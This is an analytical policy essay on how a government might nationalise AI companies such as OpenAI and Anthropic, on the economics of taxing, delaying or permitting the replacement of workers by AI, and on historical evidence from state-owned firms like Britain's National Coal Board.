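An AI company enters bankruptcy only if it files or its creditors force it to, so the government cannot simply declare it bankrupt. A judge can then approve a sale of the whole business, usually after other buyers have had a chance to bid. Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic after a collapse would therefore need money from Congress and a bid that the court accepted. If Google offered more for OpenAI's researchers and models, the judge would need a good reason to prefer the government.

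A buyer that acquires a company out of bankruptcy can leave behind most of its debts and unwanted contracts, and the other parties to those contracts become creditors with a claim on whatever money remains. A government that bought Anthropic this way would not have to take over all of its roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, as it might if it bought the shares. The cloud providers would bear much of the loss, so the government could face demands to rescue them instead.

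General Motors is the best precedent. In 2009 the Treasury financed the sale of its main business to a new company and received about 61% of the new company's shares. The Treasury put in roughly $50 billion and eventually lost about $11 billion. The sale took less than six weeks, which shows that the courts can act quickly.

### Seizure with compensation

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. A president who seized OpenAI by executive order would probably lose in court for the same reason, even if he cited an emergency.

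Congress could authorise a seizure, as it did for the railways in the First World War. The Fifth Amendment would then require "public use" and compensation. The public use requirement is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public use in *Kelo v. New London* (2005). So if Congress passed such a law, the owners' lawsuit would mostly be about the amount of compensation, and the government could take control before a court had settled it.

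Even a lawful seizure has limits. It can transfer the shares, data centres and model weights, but it can't make the researchers stay.

No such law exists, though senators have raised the idea. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, and interprets the wording as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. The same phrase appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. That bill would have the Energy Department develop options for Congress, including nationalisation, but would not authorise anyone to seize a company.

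### The price of half of OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose the government had to pay for half of OpenAI, at the valuation of $1.4 trillion that the company reportedly sought in September, and half of Anthropic at about $2 trillion:

½ × $1.4 trillion + ½ × $2 trillion = $0.7 trillion + $1 trillion = $1.7 trillion

This is close to the federal deficit for fiscal year 2025. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $68 billion a year in interest. The two companies would have to make $136 billion a year in profit, and pay all of it out, for the public's half to cover the interest.

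The money would go to the existing shareholders, not to the companies. If the government bought new shares from the companies instead, it would need twice as much. Its money would add to their value, so it would have to put in $3.4 trillion to own half of companies then worth $6.8 trillion.

The price would be lower after the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026) put the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, about 12% below its October record on November 5. Chip companies did worse, and their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

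| Fall in the companies' value | Half of OpenAI | Half of Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $700 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,700 billion |
| 12%, as for the Nasdaq | $616 billion | $880 billion | $1,496 billion |
| 25%, as for chip shares | $525 billion | $750 billion | $1,275 billion |

These are only illustrations, because neither company's value has to follow an index. A lower price also may not be a bargain, since investors may have good reasons to expect lower earnings.

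Courts normally base compensation on the market value at the time of the taking, so the date could change the amount by hundreds of billions of dollars. But they disregard any fall in price caused by the planned taking. The government could therefore pay less if investors' worries about financing had lowered the price, but not if its own nationalisation bill had done so. Anthropic's lawyers would surely argue that the Pentagon's designation had also depressed the price.

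Owners might demand more than the market price to give up control. A 20% premium would add $340 billion to the original $1.7 trillion, more than the 12% fall would save. A court would also have to value the founders' Class F share in Anthropic, because without it the government could still be outvoted.

### Why China has less need to own its AI companies

The Chinese government already has much of the control that American officials would have to buy or fight for in court. Developers must register their models, and officials can use cybersecurity reviews and data rules against a company that resists. The state can also decide who gets computing power, steer public contracts and place Communist Party representatives inside companies. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it reduces the need for formal nationalisation.

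State ownership could also damage what the government wants from these companies. China's AI industry depends on young engineers who can change jobs, competition between cities, and open-weight models that developers abroad adopt. A company that reported to a ministry might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with plenty of state-funded chips. A 2025 law confirmed private companies' place in the economy. State-owned enterprises invest in computing power and form partnerships with private developers, which gives officials influence without a takeover.

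An article in the Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider nationalisation only in unusual circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan or a company that became indispensable and refused to follow instructions. Even then, officials would probably start with stricter licences and direct orders. The lack of a formal takeover is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese company is independent. But state direction doesn't make every company part of the military, and the article finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved in military work as Anthropic and OpenAI are.

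The US is moving partway towards the Chinese model through early access, security conditions and military contracts. The main difference is that Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win at least part of its case. A Chinese company would have little chance of doing the same. Beijing can therefore change its demands faster and more easily, but the company has less protection if those demands are foolish.

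Beijing could presumably use the same powers to tell developers not to sell agents that replace workers. For now, its "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI throughout industry and services. The limits Chinese employers have faced on replacing staff with AI have come from courts applying labour law.

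## Deciding whether to permit, limit or forbid replacement: the economic case

A government can permit employers to replace workers with AI, limit replacement by taxing or delaying it, or forbid it. Economists judge these options mainly by whether replacement makes society richer and who receives the gain. An employer only has to compare the cost of a worker with the cost of the AI, so it may choose to replace workers even when doing so leaves society poorer.

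### When the employer saves and society loses

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and AI can do her job equally well for $45,000. Her employer saves $5,000 by replacing her. Society still gets the work done, but it now uses $45,000 worth of chips, electricity and engineers' time to do it. In exchange, it gets whatever she produces in her next job. Society gains only if that is worth more than the AI costs. If her next job produces and pays $30,000, society loses $15,000 a year:

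$30,000 − $45,000 = −$15,000

If the AI costs only $5,000, the same replacement makes society $25,000 richer.

| | AI costs $45,000 | AI costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer's gain** | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| **Worker's loss** | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Result for society** | −$15,000 | +$25,000 |

Cheaper AI therefore weakens the efficiency case for a limit but not the distributional case, because the worker loses $20,000 either way. With the cheaper AI, her employer could compensate her in full and still be $25,000 ahead, but it is not required to. If she never finds another job, even the $5,000 AI leaves society $5,000 poorer, not counting the value of her free time.

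The example assumes that she can't keep her job by accepting less pay. If she could, the wasteful replacement would not happen, because she would rather stay for $44,000 than leave for $30,000, and her employer would rather pay her $44,000 than buy AI for $45,000. Minimum wages, union agreements and the fear of demoralising staff often prevent such a deal. If the AI cost $5,000, a pay cut would not save her job, because she would not accept one large enough to compete.

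The example also assumes that the AI's price equals its cost. If the AI company charges $45,000 for a service that costs it $10,000 to provide, the other $35,000 is profit for its shareholders, and society gains $20,000 instead of losing $15,000. The example leaves out retraining costs, new jobs that AI may create, extra sales if prices fall, and whatever the job meant to the worker beyond the pay.

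### Taxes that favour machines

A tax can also make employers replace people when society would do better to keep them. Suppose a worker costs $50,000, including $4,000 in payroll tax, and AI costs $48,000. The employer saves $2,000 by replacing her, but the government loses $4,000. Without the tax, she would cost $46,000, which is less than the AI.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the US tax system has this effect across the economy. In their model, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. People work until an extra hour costs them as much in effort and lost free time as it brings in:

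cost of an extra hour to the worker = wage × (1 − labour market friction) × (1 − labour tax)

The friction stands for obstacles, such as wage bargaining, that keep employment too low. With a friction of 10% and a tax of 25%, a wage of $30 attracts only people who would work for $20.25. Someone who would need $25 does not take the job, although the work is worth $30.

In the model, the best remedy is to set the right taxes on labour and capital, and automation then needs no special tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the US taxed labour at 25.5–33.5%, but software and equipment at only 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. They calculate that the best rates would be 18.22% for labour and 26.65% for capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4.02%, but would raise welfare by the equivalent of only 0.38% of consumption.

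If Congress left other taxes unchanged, the best automation tax would be 10.15%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. The reasoning is that a machine barely cheaper than a worker adds almost nothing to output but still displaces the worker. The $45,000 AI, which saves 10%, would be borderline, while firms would still use the $5,000 AI. Employment would rise by 1.14%.

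These results depend on how much less people save and invest when the government taxes capital. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, points out that the model uses an elasticity of 0.67, meaning capital falls by 0.67% when investors keep 1% less of their return. Another estimate is 6 to 14, which would justify a much lower tax on capital. But that estimate came from a temporary tax break, which probably produces a larger response than a permanent one.

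In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a Cato Institute article, Michel (2026) disputes that the tax system is biased. Firms deduct wages from their taxable income immediately, so he considers it equal treatment to let them do the same with machines. He adds that payroll taxes mostly lower wages rather than raise employers' costs. If so, the worker in the payroll tax example would cost $46,000 including tax and would keep her job.

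Michel also cites estimates that put the average tax on investment at about 25% to 35%, well above the 5% figure. Those averages include very profitable investments, whereas a firm's decision to automate one more task depends on the tax on an investment that only just pays for itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), that rate is now 3.3% for corporate equipment, 1.8% for software and −47.2% (a subsidy) for research. The relevant rates are therefore low, but it is less certain that they cause much excess replacement.

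A bank that buys access to a model deducts the fee, as it would a wage. The tax advantage goes to AI companies and data centre owners, who also benefit from the state sales tax exemptions. This advantage encourages the bank to replace clerks only if those companies pass it on in lower prices.

### Workers who cannot borrow through a job loss

Even under a neutral tax system, automation may arrive too fast. Workers who lose their jobs typically see their earnings fall and later partly recover. They could live on loans in the meantime, but banks are reluctant to lend to people without work.

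*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models this problem. Firms automate one of two occupations, and its workers can move to the other only slowly. Some spend time unemployed or retraining, and all lose part of the value of their skills. Firms discount future gains at the market interest rate, but workers who have run out of savings need money now.

Suppose automation costs a family $10,000 this year and brings it $11,000 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, next year's gain is worth $11,000 / 1.05 = $10,476 today, so the family is better off. If the family is behind on its rent and would pay 30% to borrow, the gain is worth only $11,000 / 1.30 = $8,462, and automation makes it worse off.

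Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation in these conditions even if it does not care about inequality. Using American data, they find that the best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the transition takes 22 years instead of 16. Welfare rises by 0.80% for workers in automated occupations, but falls by 0.19% for other workers and by 0.08% for new generations. The overall gain is 0.20%.

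A payment of about $20,000 to the average affected worker would help these workers just as much. Beraja and Zorzi regard this as very expensive because the total would far exceed the cost of the existing American programme for workers displaced by trade. But a government that could afford it would have less reason to slow automation. They also note that AI that processes language tends to affect skilled workers, who can borrow more easily. That weakens the argument for slowing AI, though perhaps not by much, because the employment gap so far is among workers aged 22 to 25, who have had little time to save.

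### Lost customers

Workers are also customers, and a firm that replaces them reduces other firms' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study an industry of N identical firms over a single period. Wages are fixed, and the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Each replaced worker reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is her wage, η is the share of it that she recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of her income that she spends on the industry's products. The worker in the first example earned $50,000 and recovered 60% of it. If she spends half of her income in the industry, a value the paper uses for illustration, her replacement costs the industry 0.5 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $10,000 in sales. With ten firms, her own employer loses $1,000 of this and its rivals lose $9,000.

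The employer still gains from buying the $45,000 AI, since it saves $5,000 and loses $1,000 in sales. But if all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $5,000 and loses $10,000, so they would all be better off if none had done it. Yet the only firm to keep its worker would still lose $9,000 in sales and save nothing, so each firm replaces its worker whatever the others do.

In practice some tasks are harder to automate than others. If k measures how steeply the difficulty rises, firms automate too large a share of their tasks, and the excess is

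ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

as long as neither the actual share nor the best one is 0% or 100%. The excess grows with the number of competitors. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per replaced worker, or $9,000 in the example, would remove it. A tax on profits would not, because it takes the same percentage whether or not the firm automates. A universal basic income would raise spending without changing any firm's decision, and dividends from a public wealth fund would presumably do the same.

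The argument depends heavily on money leaving the industry. In a whole economy, a firm's payment to an AI company becomes income for that company's staff, suppliers and shareholders, who spend some of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that if all tasks are equally easy to automate, the problem disappears once owners spend a large enough share of their profits in the industry. The required share is ℓ divided by the saving per worker, so it is 22% for the $5,000 AI and 200%, which is impossible, for the $45,000 AI.

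Few people spend half of their income in the industry that employs them, either. A bank clerk might spend 2% on banking, which would reduce the $9,000 tax to $360. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others, so the real problem is larger than in their model. That could be true in a wave of mass layoffs. But if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. The paper describes the trap as a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis, and employment data show no wave of dismissals, so the trap is a weak basis for a tax today.

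### Steering innovation

In the models so far, the technology is mostly taken as given, and the question is how much of it firms should use. But a government can also influence what engineers develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful, if the people it helps have low incomes, and if it goes into products that need a lot of labour. One example, from their August 2020 draft, is intelligent assistants that make workers more productive.

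Korinek and Stiglitz, in their 2022 presentation of the work, divide an innovation's effect on incomes into two parts. The scale effect raises everyone's income by the same percentage, and the redistribution effect moves income between groups without changing the total. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 an economy produces and owners of capital receive $40. If an innovation raises output by 5%, the scale effect gives workers $63 and owners $42. If the redistribution effect moves $2 from workers to owners, workers end up with $61 and are still better off. If it moves $4, they end up with $59, and the innovation is labour-saving in the strict sense that it reduces what workers earn.

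Markets may produce too many innovations of this last kind. In a separate model by Stiglitz, they do, and unemployment is too high as a result. A government could respond by funding tools that assist workers, but officials would have trouble identifying them in advance. Even the call centre tool that only drafted answers could eliminate jobs if demand for the service did not grow, so officials would have to predict that demand as well as understand the software.

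Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable where the safety net is less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point it becomes less useful and the government should rely more on redistribution. The worked example suggests why, since keeping the worker employed when AI costs $5,000 means giving up $45,000 of savings to protect $20,000 of her income.

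### How large an automation tax should be

Even if automation is efficient, a government may want to tax it to reduce inequality. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, consider routine workers whose pay falls because of robots, and a government that can see people's incomes but not their occupations. If the government pays generous benefits to everyone with a routine worker's income, highly paid workers can cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap directly, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government help routine workers more.

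In their 2020 revision, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after, and then zero. The tax is temporary because it is meant to help older workers who can no longer change occupation. A permanent tax would encourage young people, who can still change, to train for work that machines will soon do. Each later government would be tempted to extend the tax to help whoever was then in routine work, so the end date has to be credible.

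Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate a tax on robots from their measured effect on wages. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the recommended tax in the published study is 1–3.7% of a robot's value. The range in the April 2022 draft was 3.78–6.42%, so the estimate is fairly sensitive to the method. The tax is small because income tax can do much of the redistribution without discouraging useful machines. It may fall even as automation spreads and inequality rises, since taxing a widely used machine reduces output more.

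| Study | Reason for the tax | Best tax | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu and colleagues** | Other taxes favour capital | 10.15% | While the bias lasts |
| **Beraja and Zorzi** | Displaced workers cannot borrow | 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years |
| **Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas** | Firms ignore rivals' lost sales | ℓ(1 − 1/N) per worker | Until workers recover their income |
| **Rebelo and colleagues** | Older routine workers cannot retrain | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades |
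| **Costinot and Werning** | Income tax cannot target occupations | 1–3.7% | May fall as automation spreads |

Most of these numbers come from studies of industrial robots, software and routine work, so they may not apply to AI. If AI mainly reduced the pay of lawyers and programmers, a tax to protect them could increase inequality.

Taxes of this size would also preserve few jobs once AI is much cheaper than people. A 7% tax would add only $350 to the price of the $5,000 AI, while replacing a person with it saves $45,000 before the tax. If the price of AI halved every year, the tax would delay each replacement by about five weeks.

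### The case for permission

Limits on replacement make customers pay more. Suppose an insurer with a million customers replaces 1,000 clerks with the $5,000 AI and saves $45 million a year. If competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, each customer pays $45 less. The clerks lose $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. The customers' total gain is more than twice the clerks' loss, though the loss is much easier to see.

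In medicine and public services, the benefit may be care that people would otherwise not get. A clinic with a budget of $10 million can provide 100,000 consultations at $100 each. If AI halves the cost of a consultation, the clinic can provide 200,000. For a patient who would have waited months for a diagnosis, being seen sooner is worth far more than the money saved. If no one would have hired a doctor for the additional patients, the extra consultations replace nobody, and a well-drafted limit on replacement would allow them.

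Small increases in growth also lead to large gains in income over time. If automation raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, incomes after 25 years would be 28% higher than they would otherwise have been. Korinek points out that the Industrial Revolution, despite its job losses, greatly increased wages, welfare and the demand for labour over 250 years. Costinot and Werning, whose theory supports a small robot tax, also find that technological progress "is always welcome" even when a government has limited means to tax the winners.

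Michel argues that investment in new tools has usually made workers more productive and raised their pay. He finds that labour's share of American income, after taxes and depreciation, is close to its long-run average of 69%. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017, but they use a different measure and cover only private businesses outside farming. Michel also objects that a tax on computing power would raise costs at each stage of production, discourage investment and push AI development abroad.

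He is less convincing when he says that such a tax would raise too little to matter. He cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 7% tax on all of it would raise $98 billion if spending did not fall. That is enough to pay 4.9 million displaced workers $20,000 each, though it would not close the federal deficit.

Some jobs are also bad for the people who do them. Content moderators watch violent videos, and other workers breathe toxic dust or lift heavy loads through the night. If these workers can find decent work elsewhere, replacing them is a benefit in itself, and a rule that preserved their jobs would not help them.

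The historical argument is weaker if AI differs from earlier machines. Korinek notes that recent automation appears to be strongly labour-saving. A gain that takes generations to arrive also does not help the people who lose their jobs first. Korinek and Stiglitz find that under plausible conditions a government could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort the economy. Permitting replacement is much easier to defend where the government actually pays that compensation.

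### The value of work beyond pay

Compensation replaces income, but a job can also provide companionship, status, a daily routine and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Stiglitz's April 2020 draft assumes that everyone able to work should have access to a well-paid job, either because jobs give life meaning or for political reasons. Readers who reject that assumption have less reason to preserve jobs that AI can do more cheaply.

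The best-known evidence that being out of work is itself harmful comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books and took less part in village life, even though they suddenly had unlimited free time. They were also very poor, so the study cannot show how they would have lived on a generous income. Many retired people live contentedly without a job, which suggests that money and social expectations explain part of the harm.

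Korinek's 2020 slides on steering progress add this to the economic model. The government chooses technologies by their effect on the sum, over all workers, of

value of what the worker's pay buys + non-monetary value of the work

An extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so in a richer society the second term should count for more. That term can also be negative, as it probably is for many content moderators.

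The non-monetary value would have to be large to change the answer in the first example. AI at $5,000 made society $25,000 richer, so the worker's old job would have to be worth at least $25,000 a year more to her than her next one, apart from the pay. A devoted teacher might feel that way, but most people who change employers probably don't. The argument is much stronger if there is no next job. Society then loses $5,000 in money alone, and any purpose or companionship she loses adds to that loss.

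### Choosing between permission, delay, a tax and a ban

If employers replace people too readily, a tax is usually better than a ban. In the first example, the ideal tax is $20,000 per replaced worker, the difference between her old pay and what she produces in her next job. The $45,000 AI would then cost the employer $65,000, so the employer would keep the worker. The $5,000 AI would cost $25,000, so the employer would still replace her. A ban would prevent both replacements, even though the second makes society richer.

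That tax is 44% of the price of the $45,000 AI, far above the percentages in the table. The figure is so high because the example assumes a large, permanent loss and rules out a pay cut. A real government would also have to set one rate without knowing each worker's prospects. If the worker could move to a job worth $48,000, a $20,000 tax would stop a replacement that would make society $3,000 richer.

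Delaying replacement makes sense for problems that time can solve. Workers who cannot borrow need a few years to retrain, and older workers may need protection until they retire, so Beraja and Zorzi's tax and Rebelo and colleagues' tax both eventually fall to zero. Cash from ordinary taxes or public dividends would often help people who have already lost their jobs more than delay would. But cash does little for a graduate deciding what to study, who may benefit more from a slower change and a clear warning that it is coming.

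The arguments from meaning and political power can support a ban on replacing people, but mainly in particular jobs. A society may want human judges because people accept their decisions, or human soldiers because they can refuse an illegal order. A ban across the whole economy would be justified only if displaced workers had few other jobs to go to, their old jobs had a large non-monetary value, and the state could not compensate them. Better AI could reduce the number of other jobs, but it would also increase the economic cost of the ban.

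For now, the economic evidence favours permitting most replacement. Employment has not fallen overall, and the models that justify a general tax mostly recommend a small or temporary one. The evidence could change quickly if displaced workers stopped finding comparable jobs. A government could use payroll records to track what these workers earn two years after losing their jobs, and pass a law now that introduces a tax if those earnings fall below a set share of their old pay. This measure would miss young people who never got a first job, so the government would need to track their employment separately.

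## What state owners have done with labour-saving technology

Managers of a state-owned AI company whose charter does not mention jobs would still have to decide whether to sell agents that replace people. State-owned developers such as Abu Dhabi's are too new for anyone to know how they would choose, so the best evidence comes from older state-owned enterprises and government offices. Public owners have sometimes kept workers they did not need, but they have also cut jobs as fast as private owners when money was short.

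### Britain's National Coal Board

The British government nationalised coal mining on 1 January 1947 and handed the mines to a new state corporation, the National Coal Board. The miners' union had campaigned for public ownership for decades. The Board's main legal duties were to mine coal and develop the industry efficiently, and they did not include preserving jobs.

Miners had to cut the coal from the seam, load it and carry it away. Private owners had already mechanised much of this work. Hansard (1956), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that in 1945 machines cut 72% of the coal and conveyed 71%, but loaded only 1⅓%. Men shovelled the rest. By 1954 machines cut 84% and conveyed 90%, but in 1955 they still loaded only 9½%.

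James Anderton, one of the Board's production managers, made the breakthrough in loading by developing a machine that sheared coal from the seam and loaded it in the same pass. The first one went into use in 1954. By 1966 Anderton's machines cut half of Britain's coal, and by about 1970 machines of all kinds loaded more than 90% of it.

| Year | Miners (approximate) | Average change per year since the previous row |
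|---|---|---|
| **1947** | 700,000 | |
| **1957** | 700,000 | None |
| **1960** | 600,000 | −33,000 |
| **1964** | 500,000 | −25,000 |
| **1970** | 300,000 | −33,000 |
| **1974** | 250,000 | −12,500 |

Employment hardly changed in the first ten years because Britain burned all the coal the Board could produce. Forecasters expected demand to grow until at least 1965, so the Board kept uneconomic pits open. Then railways, gasworks and some power stations began switching to oil. The World Socialist Movement's *The Decline of Coal* quotes the Board's reports that output fell from 223.6 million tons in 1957 to 215.8 million in 1958, and that the Board had to restrict production for the first time.

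Machines and falling demand then reduced employment together. According to Hansard (1975), a miner underground produced 43.9 hundredweight of coal per shift in 1964 and 57.4 in 1970 (a hundredweight is a twentieth of a ton). The same amount of coal therefore needed about 24% fewer shifts:

1 − 43.9 / 57.4 = 0.235

Employment fell by about 40% over those years, so higher productivity explains roughly half of the decline and lower output the rest. Some of the productivity gain came from closing the worst pits rather than from machines.

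Coal jobs had also fallen under private owners, but more slowly. Hansard's *Coal Mining Industry* gives 1,191,000 workers in 1920 and 776,000 in 1940, a loss of about 21,000 a year. From 1957 to 1970 the Board lost about 31,000 workers a year from a smaller workforce. Public ownership clearly did not prevent the decline. The comparison doesn't prove that state ownership sped it up, since the Board had better machines and a new competitor in oil.

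### How the Board closed pits

The Board avoided many dismissals by recruiting less and moving miners to other pits. From 1962 it helped miners from shrinking coalfields such as Scotland and Durham to move to Yorkshire and the Midlands. From the late 1960s the government also topped up the incomes of redundant miners aged 55 and over for up to three years. Many younger men left on their own, because other employers were hiring. An early redundancy clause was less humane, making Polish miners the first to lose their jobs if a British miner could do their work.

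The National Union of Mineworkers accepted mechanisation and did not organise a national strike against the closures of the 1960s. One reason was that its members had different interests. *Consciousness, Fatalism and Inaction* describes how Yorkshire and the East Midlands increased their share of output as machine loading spread, while South Wales had difficult geology and the lowest productivity. A Nottinghamshire miner whose pit was expanding had less reason to strike over closures in Wales. The Scottish and Welsh branches also suspected the Board of choosing militant pits for closure.

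In 1984 the union did strike over closures. About 142,000 miners took part, and the union lost after almost a year. By then more than three million people in Britain were unemployed, so a miner who lost his job had far worse prospects than in 1965. The Board had been able to shrink peacefully mainly because its miners could find other work. A government that expected AI to eliminate many kinds of jobs at once could not count on displaced workers finding other jobs.

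### Why politicians may keep surplus workers

The usual economic theory of state ownership predicts too many workers rather than too few. Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, argue that politicians gain support from people in jobs that the firm does not need and that pay more than the market wage. Surplus jobs cost the treasury

T = αt + (1 − α)wL

where L is the number of surplus workers, w is the wage, t is the subsidy the firm receives, and α is the share of its profits that belongs to private owners.

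Suppose a firm has 1,000 surplus workers who each cost $50,000, or $50 million in total. If the state owns the whole firm, the treasury forgoes $50 million in profit. If private investors own it, they will want a subsidy of at least $50 million to keep the workers. With a $50 million subsidy, the treasury loses the same amount either way. But Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny's *A Theory of Privatisation* (1996) argues that politicians find it harder to sustain a subsidy to a private firm than to waste a state firm's profits. Selling the firm therefore tends to eliminate the surplus jobs.

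The theory also implies that who controls a firm can matter more than who receives its profits. Shleifer and Vishny find that a state firm usually sheds surplus workers once politicians hand control to its managers, even if the treasury still receives the profits. A state-owned AI company with independent managers might therefore behave much like a private one.

There is some evidence that state bodies overstaff. Shleifer and Vishny cite research on American local services in which government agencies used 20–30% more people than private contractors for the same output. Their claim that Britain's Labour Party long kept inefficient coal mines open to please the unions is less convincing, because mining employment fell especially fast under the Labour government of the 1960s. Hansard (1966) records a net loss of 41,043 workers in the year to March 1966, compared with an average of 27,000 a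 year from 1960 to mid-1965. The claim fits the later 1970s better, since employment fell much more slowly then.

Politicians may value surplus jobs, but they also want to spend money on other things. In the 1960s the Labour Party wanted cheap energy and a modern economy, and it did not think the unions' support was worth an unlimited subsidy.

### What happened when governments sold their firms

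If state owners keep surplus workers, we would expect private buyers to dismiss them, as they did in Mexico. *The Benefits of Privatization* (La Porta and López-de-Silanes, 1999) studied 170 firms that the government sold between 1983 and 1991, including steelmakers, airlines and a football team. By 1993, employment at the average firm had fallen about 53% from its average over the four years before the sale, with declines among both office and manual workers. Relative to the employment trend elsewhere in the same industries, the fall was about 35%.

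Sales rose by 54% after inflation despite the cuts, while the firms' stock of machinery and buildings barely changed. The new owners therefore mainly removed workers the firms had not needed and used idle capacity, rather than replacing people with machines. However, half of the managers who answered a survey also gave new production processes the highest score as a reason for better profits. La Porta and López-de-Silanes estimate that at most 31% of the average firm's gain in profitability came at the expense of laid-off workers, and 5% from higher prices. They attribute the rest to productivity.

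The Mexican state had also begun cutting jobs itself. Among firms with full records, employment fell by an average of 17% in the three years before the sale, probably because officials wanted to make the firms more attractive to buyers. A government that plans to sell an AI company may likewise start acting like a private owner before the sale.

The results were different in Eastern Europe. *Employment and Wage Effects of Privatization* (Brown, Earle and Telegdy, 2008) followed about 30,000 initially state-owned manufacturing firms in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. It compared privatized firms with those still in state ownership in the same industry and year. Sales to domestic owners had almost no effect on employment and reduced wages by a few per cent. Sales to foreign owners mostly increased both.

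Simple comparisons of employment in private and state firms would have been badly misleading, because investors had bought different kinds of firms than the state kept. Domestically owned private firms had about 39% fewer workers than state firms in Hungary, but 2.7 times as many in Russia. Both differences almost disappeared when the study followed the same firms over time.

Brown and colleagues explain the small effect on jobs by splitting it in two:

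change in employment = change in output − change in output per worker

The changes are in logarithms, and small ones are close to percentage changes. If a new owner raises output per worker by 25% and sales stay the same, a firm with 1,000 workers needs only 800. If sales also rise by 25%, it still needs all 1,000. In Hungary and Romania, domestic owners raised both productivity and output, and the effects on jobs roughly cancelled out. In Russia and Ukraine, they changed both very little. Foreign owners raised output more than productivity, so they hired more workers.

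The Eastern European study is the stronger test of ownership, because it has many more firms, follows them for longer and compares them with firms still in state hands. The Mexican study had only one year of data after the sales. The near-zero result in Eastern Europe means that private owners cut no more jobs than the state did, but jobs in state firms were not safe either. Industrial employment fell sharply across the region in the 1990s, and governments that could no longer afford their surplus workers let them go.

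### Robots in Chinese state firms

*The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence on whether state firms use robots. It draws on a survey of 1,115 manufacturers in Guangdong and Hubei, 8.6% of which used robots in 2015. State-owned firms, including collectively owned ones, were 4.2 percentage points less likely to use them than private firms of similar size, industry and capital per worker. The margin of error for that gap includes zero, and the gap shrank to 2.3 points when the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

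State firms may respond less to market forces than private firms do. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (Fan, Hu and Tang, 2021) found some support for this by comparing neighbouring cities on either side of provincial borders. From 2008 to 2012, a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points, which is large compared with the average probability of 0.19%. The effect was stronger in private firms, so a state firm may be slower to replace workers when they become more expensive.

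But the government can also tell its firms to automate. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) reports that in June regulators launched a campaign to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots by the end of the year. Each participating state-owned enterprise must find at least ten uses for them. Few private customers want to test robots that still struggle in ordinary workplaces, so the state is using its own firms to create a market.

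Chinese officials have also subsidised automation at firms they do not own. Cheng and colleagues quote a *People's Daily* article about a programme for "replacement of workers with robots" in Dongguan, a manufacturing city. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied and had cut 71,000 jobs. The deputy mayor said that more than three-quarters of participating firms had kept or increased their total workforce. Even if that is true, it does not show what happened to workers at the other firms, and a party newspaper may not be a reliable source on a government programme's failures.

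### The US government cuts its own staff

A government can replace people with AI without owning an AI company, because it employs many people itself. The US government made unusually large cuts to its workforce in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covers 22 major agencies in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Nearly 378,000 employees left and about 127,000 joined. The total workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11%.

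The government made most of these cuts through resignation offers, early retirement and limits on hiring, rather than by automating the jobs first. The cuts ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education. Both departments have a lot of office work, so the administration's priorities seem to explain the difference better than AI does.

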